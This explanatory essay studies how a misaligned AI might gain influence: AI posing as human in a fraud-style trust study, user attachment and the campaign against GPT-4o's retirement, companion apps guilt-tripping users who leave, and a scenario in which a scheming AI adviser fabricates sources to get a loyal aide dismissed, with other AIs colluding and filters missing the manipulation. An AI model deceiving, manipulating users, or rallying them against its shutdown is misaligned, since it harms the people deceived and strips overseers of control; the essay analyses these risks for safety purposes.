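A misaligned AI does not have to be impulsive. In Bostrom's account of a takeover, the AI behaves pleasantly for as long as that serves its plan. The disagreeable people in Anderson's studies lost power because of how they treated their colleagues, not because of what they privately felt. An AI that was consistently patient and helpful would not lose power this way, even if it cared about nobody.

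Human manipulators may also depend on meeting people in person. The Program on Negotiation article describes an experiment in which students with psychopathic and similar traits bargained over concert tickets. They did much better face to face than by computer chat, where they did worse than other negotiators. Such people may need their voice and expression to charm or intimidate others, whereas AI systems using only text have been more persuasive than skilled humans.

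An AI may not have a single identity. Tit-for-tat works only if players know whom they are dealing with, and a person who cheats a business partner usually has to keep the same name afterward. An AI could write under many names and abandon any that became suspect. But nobody would trust a new name at first, so switching names would suit an AI seeking many small gains better than one trying to become a minister's closest adviser.

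Reputation would constrain an AI that people knew by name, perhaps more than it constrains a person. If one copy of a popular assistant defrauded a user and the story got out, people might stop trusting every copy. The AI could also be caught, because written conversations leave records that a company or the police can search. But those records only help if someone reading them recognizes the manipulation, and friendly messages may not look suspicious.

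### A week of text messages

Romance fraud suggests that manipulators don't need to feel real affection for their victims. A criminal befriends or courts someone online for weeks before asking for money. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations. Most had low-level jobs, and many were trafficking victims whom gangs had forced to write messages from scripts. These workers had little reason to feel affection for the people they wrote to, yet the business makes a great deal of money. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, although senior human staff still handled the final stage, when victims handed over money.

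Gressel and colleagues then compared how well an AI and human operators built trust. They recruited volunteers, mainly through a university, for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. The 22 people who completed it exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI instructed to deny being one. Participants believed both were human. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic, and no money was involved.

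At the end, participants rated how much they trusted and felt connected to each partner. The AI scored higher on emotional trust, on connection and on the overall average, where a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It also scored higher on reliability and on a scale of trust in online contacts, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one called it "a very good listener".

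On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human operators persuaded 18% (about four).

This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. By a standard test, the difference between the AI and the human is significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who said yes to the human also said yes to the AI. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may simply have preferred one of them. The operators were not professional criminals with months of practice. Installing an app is a small request, and the researchers had told participants to keep talking, whereas a real target can stop replying.

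The trust results still bear on the argument about social bonds. Participants had no bond with either partner at the start, and within a week many of them trusted the AI and enjoyed its company. Nothing suggests that their bond with the AI would have been stronger if the AI had returned it. The AI sometimes forgot a participant's name and recovered by apologizing for being forgetful. A more capable system would probably make fewer mistakes.

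But the AI had a false human identity, with a job, a family and hobbies. Some participants suspected it was an AI, and nearly all of them accepted its denials. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly, which Gressel and colleagues attribute to hindsight. The experiment therefore shows what an AI can do when people think it is human, and the results may not apply to an AI that everyone knows is an AI.

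Gressel and colleagues also ran 250 simulated conversations from the early stages of such frauds through three commercial filters to test whether software would catch the manipulation. The filters flagged at most 19% of the conversations, and every flag was a mistake, such as labeling a friendly joke as harassment. The filters checked messages one at a time, and no single message looked harmful. Gressel and colleagues recommend software that tracks the whole conversation instead.

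### Sympathy from a machine

People often rate AI-written sympathy highly. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes four experiments in which 556 people compared replies to someone's account of a good or bad experience. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and still preferred them when they knew who had written each reply. These participants were judging replies to someone else, but people who talked to an AI about giving to charity also found it more empathetic than professional canvassers.

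People value sympathy less when they know it comes from a machine. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 people across nine studies received AI-written replies to their own emotional experiences. Those who were told that a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive than those who were told that an AI had, and it made them feel better. The gap came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that a supposedly human writer had used AI also valued the reply less.

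Labeling political arguments as AI-written had no such effect on their persuasiveness. The difference makes sense because a reader can judge an argument without knowing who made it, but "I feel for you" means little if the speaker feels nothing. An AI that relied on sympathy would therefore have more reason to pose as a person than one that relied on arguments.

AI sympathy can still be useful despite this loss of value. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose whether a human or an AI would respond to them, and always told them the truth about the source. Across four studies, participants chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic, said they felt more heard by the AI, and thought it had put in more effort.

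In the last of these studies, where 148 people described situations from their own lives, the AI's advantage was only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants chose the source for each situation, so they may have sent the AI the problems it handled best. The human replies also came from strangers. Wenger and colleagues point out that sympathy from someone the person already knows might be worth more, and that people might come to value an AI's sympathy differently after dealing with it repeatedly, as long-term users of companion chatbots do.

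## People who become attached to chatbots

People can feel affection whether or not it is returned. Readers grieve for characters in novels, and many people now feel something similar for chatbots. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) surveyed 2,028 adults representative of the British population. A third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users turned to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT rather than apps designed for companionship.

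Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (404 Media, November 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. But about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, so people without one could make up at most about a fifth of those who had used AI as a companion.

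Turning to an AI for company doesn't mean being attached to it. Attachment is easier to see when a company takes the chatbot away.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. It was warm and sometimes flattering, and in April 2025 OpenAI had to reverse an update that made it too agreeable. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch presentation.

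Protests began within hours. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Another user, who had a companion called Rui, insisted that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some users had said that nobody had ever supported them before, and Altman called this reason for their attachment "heartbreaking".

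GPT-4o's reprieve lasted six months. In September 2025, an OpenAI executive confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during sensitive or emotional conversations, whichever model the user had picked. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. The #keep4o movement accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes others who started building their own substitutes. OpenAI retired the model on the planned date.

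Some of them were still asking for GPT-4o back in October 2026, when they crowded into an online question session with Altman, according to QbitAI's Chinese-language *Eight months after its removal, the campaign to save GPT-4o is still going* (2026). One supporter had just proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that other people could run it. Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

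The campaign was loud but fairly small. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026, written by 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten each. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the 0.1% still using GPT-4o in January 2026 were several hundred thousand people. Even if every campaigner was among them, campaigners made up only one or two in a hundred.

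Attachment was one of several reasons people wanted to keep GPT-4o. In Lai's sample of 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025, about 27% expressed attachment and 13% were about depending on the model for work. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% the rights of users. Lai also found that posts complaining about the loss of model choice were nearly twice as likely as other posts to mention rights (28% versus 15%), but not detectably more likely to mention grief. OpenAI may therefore have been responding as much to customers' annoyance as to their grief.

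### What the attachment achieved

The users got a large company to reverse a decision, which most persuaders can't do. But they were asking for something they already wanted, and nothing suggests that GPT-4o had a plan to save itself. The concession also required little of OpenAI. Once the company had a replacement it was satisfied with, the users' feelings didn't stop it from retiring the model, because it owned the model.

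Delaying an AI's retirement could still be dangerous if the AI were misaligned, since people's main remedy would be to switch it off. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety problem. Users' opposition delayed GPT-4o's retirement by six months, even though the model wasn't trying to avoid it. A system that was trying could privately tell each user that the company was about to kill it.

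Attached users in China had less success. On 15 July 2026, the day new rules on humanlike AI took effect, at least two major platforms removed the companions that their users had created. The rules forbid services from inducing emotional dependence or offering minors virtual partners. Jiang's Chinese-language *My AI lover vanished this summer* (2026) describes users who took screenshots of years of conversation, tried to rebuild their companions on their own computers, and complained about the platforms or sued them. A month later the platforms had not responded publicly. One woman, who had told nobody about her AI partner, said that you can't fight a big company.

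### Personas that users helped to spread

In September 2025 the forum LessWrong published Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, based on a search through hundreds or perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. Lopez found people posting messages on behalf of chatbot characters, or personas, that claimed to be conscious and kept returning to the same few subjects, especially spirals. Lopez thought the personas were getting users to serve the personas' interests, for example by helping to "awaken" more personas. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, describes the personas as spreading between users and AI models through "seeds" and "spores", which are bits of text that people pass on.

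Anyone can read the posts, but the idea that they serve a chatbot's interests is conjecture. A chatbot trained on a lot of fiction about awakening machines will readily play one when a user invites it to, and text that people enjoy copying will spread even if no system intends it to. The users' motives aren't clear either. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that users might see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow sentient beings, which would be misguided altruism rather than parasitism.

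Nobody knows how many such users there are, because Lopez searched for them specifically and didn't compare their number with that of ordinary accounts. Lopez also says that psychosis was the exception and that many cases seemed fairly harmless. Still, people did unpaid work as human proxies for a character with no legal existence, apparently because they cared about the character, although copying and posting text takes very little effort.

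### Delusions after long conversations

Other reported cases are more serious. In August 2025 the *New York Times* described a corporate recruiter near Toronto, with no history of mental illness, who talked to ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks. He came to believe he had discovered a kind of mathematics that endangered the internet's security, and with the chatbot's encouragement he wrote to warn security experts and government agencies. He gave up the belief after Google's chatbot, Gemini, told him it was almost certainly false.

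ChatGPT had influenced him for weeks, far longer than any single conversation in a persuasion experiment. But it had agreed with and flattered him rather than pursuing a plan, and the people he wrote to had no reason to believe him. That would limit what an AI could gain from such a person, because someone who contacts a security agency about a revelation from a chatbot quickly loses credibility.

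In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages amount to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people ill. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, a rate more than four times OpenAI's figure. A service this popular would have hundreds of thousands of users with psychotic symptoms even if it harmed none of them. Someone who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness, and the chatbot's agreement may then make the illness worse. We can't tell from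 reports of single cases how much the chatbot contributed.

*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a study of the companion chatbot Replika, which found that people could form attachment bonds with it when they were distressed and isolated. For *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. How much people used the chatbots didn't directly predict how lonely they were. Neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use were better predictors.

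*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to reduce emotional dependence on the chatbot. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more.

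If an AI wanted to influence a lonely person, it would not matter whether the AI had caused the loneliness. But the cause would affect how many people the AI could reach. If only people who are already isolated or unwell become strongly attached to chatbots, the AI could not reach most officials, engineers and soldiers this way.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether attachment also develops in the general population. They made five versions of one AI model by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. The coldest version was formal and impersonal. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user. The 2,028 people from their survey each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506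 people had one conversation each.

The table shows how much higher people scored on a 100-point scale with the warmer versions than with the colder ones in the month-long trial.

| Outcome | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 points |
| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points |
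| Believing that AI is really conscious | 4.9 points |
| Relying on the AI, including acting on its advice | 2.7 points |

Participants became more attached to the AI while enjoying it less. In the first conversation they found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Sadness at parting rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, with most of the rise in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and for every 23 people given a warmer version, one additional person developed this pattern. A month of conversations with a warmer AI did not detectably improve participants' mental health or social lives.

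At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds were about twice as high as in the group that had talked to it once, so this wasn't only politeness. The sample was representative of the population, so few of these people can have been desperately lonely.

People became most attached to a moderately warm version of the AI, and the warmest version put some people off. The typical model that companies released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that moderate level of warmth. The experiment also shows that the AI's own feelings matter little to the bond, since the researchers controlled its warmth with a single number and people's attachment changed when they changed that number.

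Some companion apps manipulate people to keep them talking. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had software pose as a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion app, and then say goodbye. More than a third of the time, the apps responded with a manipulative tactic, such as implying that the app would be hurt if the user left, pressing the user to answer a question, or ignoring the goodbye. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics made them more inclined to leave the app for good.

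These participants had only just met the chatbot, so the tactics didn't depend on a bond. The tactics later reduced goodwill, so an AI that needed someone for years would do better to let them log off.

### From attachment to influence

Wanting a chatbot's company may make people more likely to do what it asks. The psychologist Robert Cialdini observed that people agree more readily to requests from someone they like, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) applies his observation to chatbots. So far, experiments give only weak support to the idea that this applies to chatbots.

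In the month-long British trial, people felt much better understood by a warm AI but relied on it only slightly more. Reliance was the only measure in the table that included acting on the AI's advice.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask an AI for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. Over the five days, they felt closer to the AI and became more willing to take its advice. By the end, they were more comfortable asking it for advice than asking a friend or an expert. But they had also come to see it as more competent and more useful, and either of those could explain why they took its advice. Giving the AI personal information about them didn't make them feel closer to it, or make them accept more suggestions that were impossible in a task about finding new uses for a household object.

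*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had tried sharing their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time, even if they hadn't chosen it at first. An AI could therefore gain influence partly because people turn to it first, before any friend has had a chance to disagree with it.

A friendly manner doesn't necessarily make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people whether an imaginary city should approve a budget that experts recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. Most of those who had approved the budget changed their minds, whatever the assistant's manner, but a version that also greeted people, praised their questions and added emojis was less persuasive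 than a neutral one. People had only a few minutes with the assistant, which isn't a relationship, and they may have found its compliments insincere.

Two other results hint at an effect of real closeness, but neither establishes one. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) tested a chatbot that collected for charity on 360 people. Donations were about €1 larger for each extra point of closeness people felt to the chatbot. But the personality the researchers gave it didn't affect donations, and generous people may feel closer to anyone who collects for charity. When Velez and colleagues had a familiar chatbot argue covertly about basic income, it moved the views of people who already trusted it by 0.060 standard deviations and those of other people by 0.021. Both effects are tiny, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

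None of these experiments directly tested whether becoming attached to an AI makes people more likely to do what it asks. A direct test would randomly assign some people to talk with an AI for several weeks and others to have no contact with it, and then have that AI ask both groups to make the same sacrifice. In the experiment that imitated romance fraud through a week of text messages, nearly half the participants installed an app at the AI's request, but the researchers didn't measure how many would have done so on the first day.

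### What a real friend adds

A study of American voters gives some idea of how much influence a human bond can have. Before the 2018 midterm elections, an app called Outvote prompted users to text their friends and urge them to vote, and it randomized part of this process. *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout...* (Aaron Schein and colleagues, 2021) estimated that a friend's text raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points. That is among the largest effects researchers have reported for any way of getting people to vote.

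The estimate is imprecise, partly because many users didn't text the friends the app suggested, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 15.3 points. The study also compared a friend's message with no message, rather than with the same message from a stranger, so the friendship may not explain the whole effect. Most people also already approve of voting, and a friend who asked them for money or asked them to break a rule would probably persuade fewer of them.

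A friend can influence you partly because they will still be there next week and may ask whether you voted. A chatbot with a memory can ask too. But people usually mind disappointing a friend because they think the friend will really be disappointed, and most participants in the British trial still didn't believe that AI was conscious. Talking to the warmer versions for a month weakened that doubt, though a single conversation didn't.

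Far more people could also form a bond with a chatbot than with any one person. Nobody has shown that a request from ChatGPT would influence attached users as much as a text from a friend, but if it did, one request to the 1.2 million users with signs of heightened attachment would get about 100,000 extra people to act. They would be scattered across the world and unknown to one another, and each would have done one small thing.

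## An AI adviser that officials have come to trust

A politician who would never confide in a chatbot might still ask one to check a speech and keep using it because its suggestions were good. The 2026 LessWrong post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how a misaligned AI could exploit such trust without anyone feeling affection for it.

The AI in the post is far more capable than today's systems. It outperforms people at every job that can be done remotely and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. The post also assumes that nobody has taken precautions and that the AI is trying hard to make people believe particular falsehoods, either because it wants power or because a foreign state has tampered with its training. The post describes what could happen under these pessimistic assumptions and does not predict that it will.

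### From good advice to a false accusation

The politician in the story has relied on the AI for some time. The politician once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, the politician's approval rating collapsed, and the AI worked for hours to help limit the damage. The politician concluded that it was wise to listen when the AI objected.

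Later the AI reports that a long-time human adviser is secretly working against the politician. The accusation is false, but over the next month several sources seem to support it.

| What reaches the politician | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| A warning about the adviser | the AI |
| A remark that the adviser has been absent and leaves much of his work to his AI | the chief of staff, in an office full of people who use AI |
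| A think tank's graphs showing that the adviser's foreign policy ideas were bad | fabricated by AI |
| Angry emails about an issue the adviser said to ignore | some from real constituents, some from AI, with algorithms amplifying both |
| The case in the adviser's defence | the AI, which picks the weakest arguments |

The politician asks the AI for the other side of the story. By the end, six other sources seem to confirm the accusation, but all of them trace back in some way to the AI.

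A simple calculation shows how misleading that is. Suppose the politician starts with odds of 1 to 50 that the adviser is disloyal, and each piece of evidence is twice as likely to turn up if the adviser is disloyal as if he is loyal. Six independent pieces would double the odds six times, to 64 to 50, a 56% probability of disloyalty. If all six repeat one source, they count as a single piece, so the odds double only once, to 2 to 50, and the probability is about 4%.

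The politician could investigate, but checking the AI's claims takes time. According to the post, politicians who check everything are likely to lose to rivals who don't. This politician has also suffered before for ignoring the AI. The decision may not even feel like a major one, since the AI has often made surprising claims that turned out to be true.

The post argues only that such an AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as turning against a loyal colleague, not that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. Advisers are sometimes disloyal, so an accusation of disloyalty would pass the ordinary checks that Mercier calls open vigilance. One commenter asked what catastrophic thing an AI could talk people into that human advisers couldn't. The post's author had no example, but replied that many decisions could be harmless individually and disastrous together, and that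 getting certain advisers dismissed might be one such decision.

### A good record in place of friendship

In this story, the human adviser has a long relationship with the politician but still loses his influence to the AI, whose record of being right earns it much of the same trust. The objection from missing bonds is that people listen to those they know and trust, and an AI would be a stranger. But we take a friend's advice partly because the friend means well and partly because the friend has usually been right. The AI's record gives people the second reason, and a busy person may not notice that the first is missing.

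The AI doesn't need standing either, because the politician already has the authority to dismiss the human adviser. By dismissing the adviser, the politician unknowingly acts as the AI's proxy.

But a good record shows that an adviser is able, not that it is loyal. Suppose that an honest AI and a scheming one are each right about 95% of ordinary questions, and that the scheming one lies only when a rare opportunity arises. Both are equally likely to build up a record of two hundred pieces of good advice, so the politician can't use that record to work out which one is giving the advice. A human schemer could build up a good record too, but would have to work for years and risk losing a career and friends if caught.

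Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, suggests why people might miss the difference. He argues that conversational AI gives off "honest non-signals", real qualities that don't indicate what they would in a person. Someone who talks fluently about tax law has usually studied it, but an AI writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. A colleague who stays late to help you gives up an evening, whereas helping you requires no sacrifice from an AI. People discount an advertiser's boasts because they know that boasting takes little effort and can see what the advertiser wants. An AI's help looks as if it took effort, and the AI has no visible reason to mislead anyone.

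Some people see AI as disinterested. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) describes a study in which 302 people considered either an AI that checked compliance with moral rules or an AI that made moral decisions. When they explained their views, 35% of the first group and 18% of the second mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives.

Maynard also warns that people may let an AI do their evaluating for them. A user who asks an AI whether an argument is good, or whether to trust a source, no longer has an independent check on the AI. The politician makes this mistake by asking the AI for the evidence in the adviser's favour.

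Maynard presents his argument as a hypothesis that nobody has directly tested, and he sets deliberate manipulation aside. The argument should still apply to a scheming AI, since it would be just as fluent and helpful as an honest one. But he expects the effect to be weaker when people know the subject well, compare the AI with other sources, or realize that a decision is important. Dismissing a long-time adviser is an important decision about someone the politician knows well, so on Maynard's account the politician would probably be more careful than with a routine question. People might also learn to discount an AI's fluency, as they learned to discount advertising during the twentieth century.

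He speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable than others because they use AI more, may be overconfident about spotting its mistakes, and are good at finding reasons for what they already believe. Many senior officials fit that description, but their experience could equally make them better judges of what an AI tells them.

### Experiments on following an AI's advice

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested whether an AI's record affects how far people follow its advice. They used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 after learning you could get $300 online.

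In one of their three studies, 490 people answered a dilemma and then tried out an AI called AdviceAI on other problems. Half got sensible advice, and the other half got nonsense, such as dealing with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance and potted plants. Everyone then saw a sensible-sounding recommendation from AdviceAI, either selfish or altruistic, about the original dilemma and answered it again.

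People who had received good advice trusted AdviceAI much more than people who had received nonsense, but they didn't follow it more. The selfish and altruistic recommendations moved answers about 24 points apart on a 100-point scale after good advice and about 29 points apart after nonsense. The difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance.

This result fits poorly with the LessWrong scenario, which depends heavily on the AI's record. But three exchanges are a very short record, and nobody in the study had suffered for ignoring the AI. The result also suggests that an AI may not need a long record to influence small decisions.

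In another study, AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to 663 people with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. The recommendation alone moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and the researchers detected no additional effect from good reasons. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this result and advise caution about it. They conclude that people defer to an AI whenever its advice seems good enough. If so, a plausible accusation might succeed where an outlandish one would fail, which fits the post's limited claim.

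Researchers disagree about how much an AI's influence depends on giving reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's moral recommendations influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans did when the AI explained them, and less when it didn't. A capable adviser could explain its advice in any case.

How much people say they trust an AI is a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies in which more than 2,600 people trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, even when the advice was the same. But Landes and colleagues told 189 people that identical advice came from either ChatGPT or a philosopher, and it was equally persuasive in both cases, even though people rated the philosopher as more trustworthy.

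People can also trust an AI adviser more than a human one without being more influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 572 people. Some served as advisers, and the others decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those deciding rated ChatGPT as considerably more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they planned to give an average of £26 after talking to ChatGPT, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

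ChatGPT was not instructed to persuade anyone in this experiment. It affirmed what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the prize, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but it suggested that users give only about £37 on average. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a trusted adviser had a goal of its own. The results do suggest that such an adviser might avoid suspicion by agreeing with people, because participants thought that advisers who agreed with them, human or AI, were less manipulative.

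Each of these experiments tested members of the public in a single session. Nobody has yet tested whether an official who had received months of good advice from an AI would make a serious mistake on its recommendation.

### Would officials use the AI, believe it and go on believing it?

The post considers three reasons why the scenario might fail. One is that governments adopt technology slowly, so the AI might never get near the people it needed to influence, but the post gives examples of governments already using AI or planning to. In January 2026, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and said leading models would soon run on all of the department's classified and unclassified networks. Many legislative staff use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates, and an American general said that he and "Chat"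 had become "really close lately".

This reply has the most evidence of any in the post, but its examples show that officials use AI, not that they defer to it. A case that a commenter added comes closer to showing deference. When British police banned an Israeli football team's fans from a match, they cited evidence that an AI had made up, including a visit by the team that never happened. The police chief later apologized and resigned. The AI had made an error rather than pursued a plan, but the error still helped justify an official decision. Somebody caught it, which was fairly easy because anyone can look up whether a football match took place, but a claim about an adviser's private loyalties is much harder to check.

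People are also stubborn, especially about beliefs they have reasons to keep. According to the post, however, politicians would have incentives to believe the AI. Following its advice would help them win elections, their colleagues would believe it too, and it could frame each claim to fit what they already thought. This is a plausible argument rather than a finding. The argument is strongest for claims that a politician has no strong feelings about, which probably excludes claims about an old colleague. The earlier experiments give mixed evidence on this point, since AI changed people's opinions more easily than it got them to give something up.

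The remaining objection is that somebody would expose the lie, for example the accused adviser when he defends himself. But according to the post, people often cling to false beliefs when corrected, and an AI that sorts and summarises a politician's reading could hide the correction or present it unfairly. The post's historical example, tobacco executives who long maintained that smoking was safe, is weak because company documents show that many of them knew about the danger and were lying.

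Other AI systems might also expose the lie. The post replies that they might collude with the first AI or never have access to what it said. Even if two trusted systems contradicted each other, the politician might pick one arbitrarily or dismiss the disagreement as a routine glitch. The evidence favours the objection more than the reply, since corrections by an AI worked well in the conspiracy experiments. In a real government, though, somebody would have to arrange for those corrections.

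A commenter also objected that the AI would be much like a technical adviser. Human experts often exaggerate the threats they specialise in or have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived this. The post's author replied that a human adviser can rarely influence many decision-makers at once, and that politicians still do most of their own thinking about whom to believe. An AI could advise the politician, the staff and the rival faction at the same time, and prepare the summaries they all read. The commenter accepted that officials would be tempted to defer to such capable systems, but thought the word "persuasion" was misleading because the danger would come from the AI's competence. That seems right, so tests of persuasive skill could miss the problem.

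Distrust might also keep people from employing such an AI at all. Grace argues that even a loyal AI is risky to use, because employers can't check what it values. She expects them to prefer people using ordinary software for jobs where trust matters, unless the AI is hugely better at those jobs. But she says its advantage could be large enough to justify the risk.

Her point amounts to weighing the value of better advice against the risk of betrayal. If an AI adviser is worth $1 million a year more than a human one, and a betrayal would cost $50 million, the AI is worth using when the chance of betrayal is below 2% a year. Nobody knows how to measure that chance, and a good record doesn't establish it. Politicians may also take the risk too readily, because they would benefit from the better advice while the public bore much of the harm from a betrayal. The Pentagon's plans suggest that distrust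 isn't keeping AI out of government, although an institution can use AI widely and still keep it away from its most sensitive decisions.

### Safeguards

The post mostly proposes ways to stop one AI from becoming everybody's only source. Governments could use several AI systems with conflicting goals and have each one look for the others' lies. They could also keep copies of the same AI from coordinating, for instance by not giving them a large shared memory. Outside researchers could test whether models tell the truth and publicize the results when they don't, and developers could retrain models caught lying. The post also suggests helping officials recognize AI-written material, examining a model's internal workings for signs of deception, and rewarding it for confessing.

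According to the post, none of these measures clearly solves the problem. Training an AI to value truth is especially doubtful, because an AI that is lying to officials has already failed that training. Officials would also have to stay alert all the time, because the AI would need to succeed only occasionally. Still, several of the measures would also help against honest mistakes, so governments have reason to adopt them even if they think a scheming AI is unlikely. A simpler measure is to ask where each supporting source got its information. In the story, this would have shown that all six confirmations came from one source.

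### Handing over decisions willingly

An AI would not need to deceive anyone if people chose to let it decide. In November 2026, AI companies argued publicly about whether people should. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Her sources were people familiar with the company's internal discussions.

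Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

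Executives at rival companies had already spoken against handing control to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

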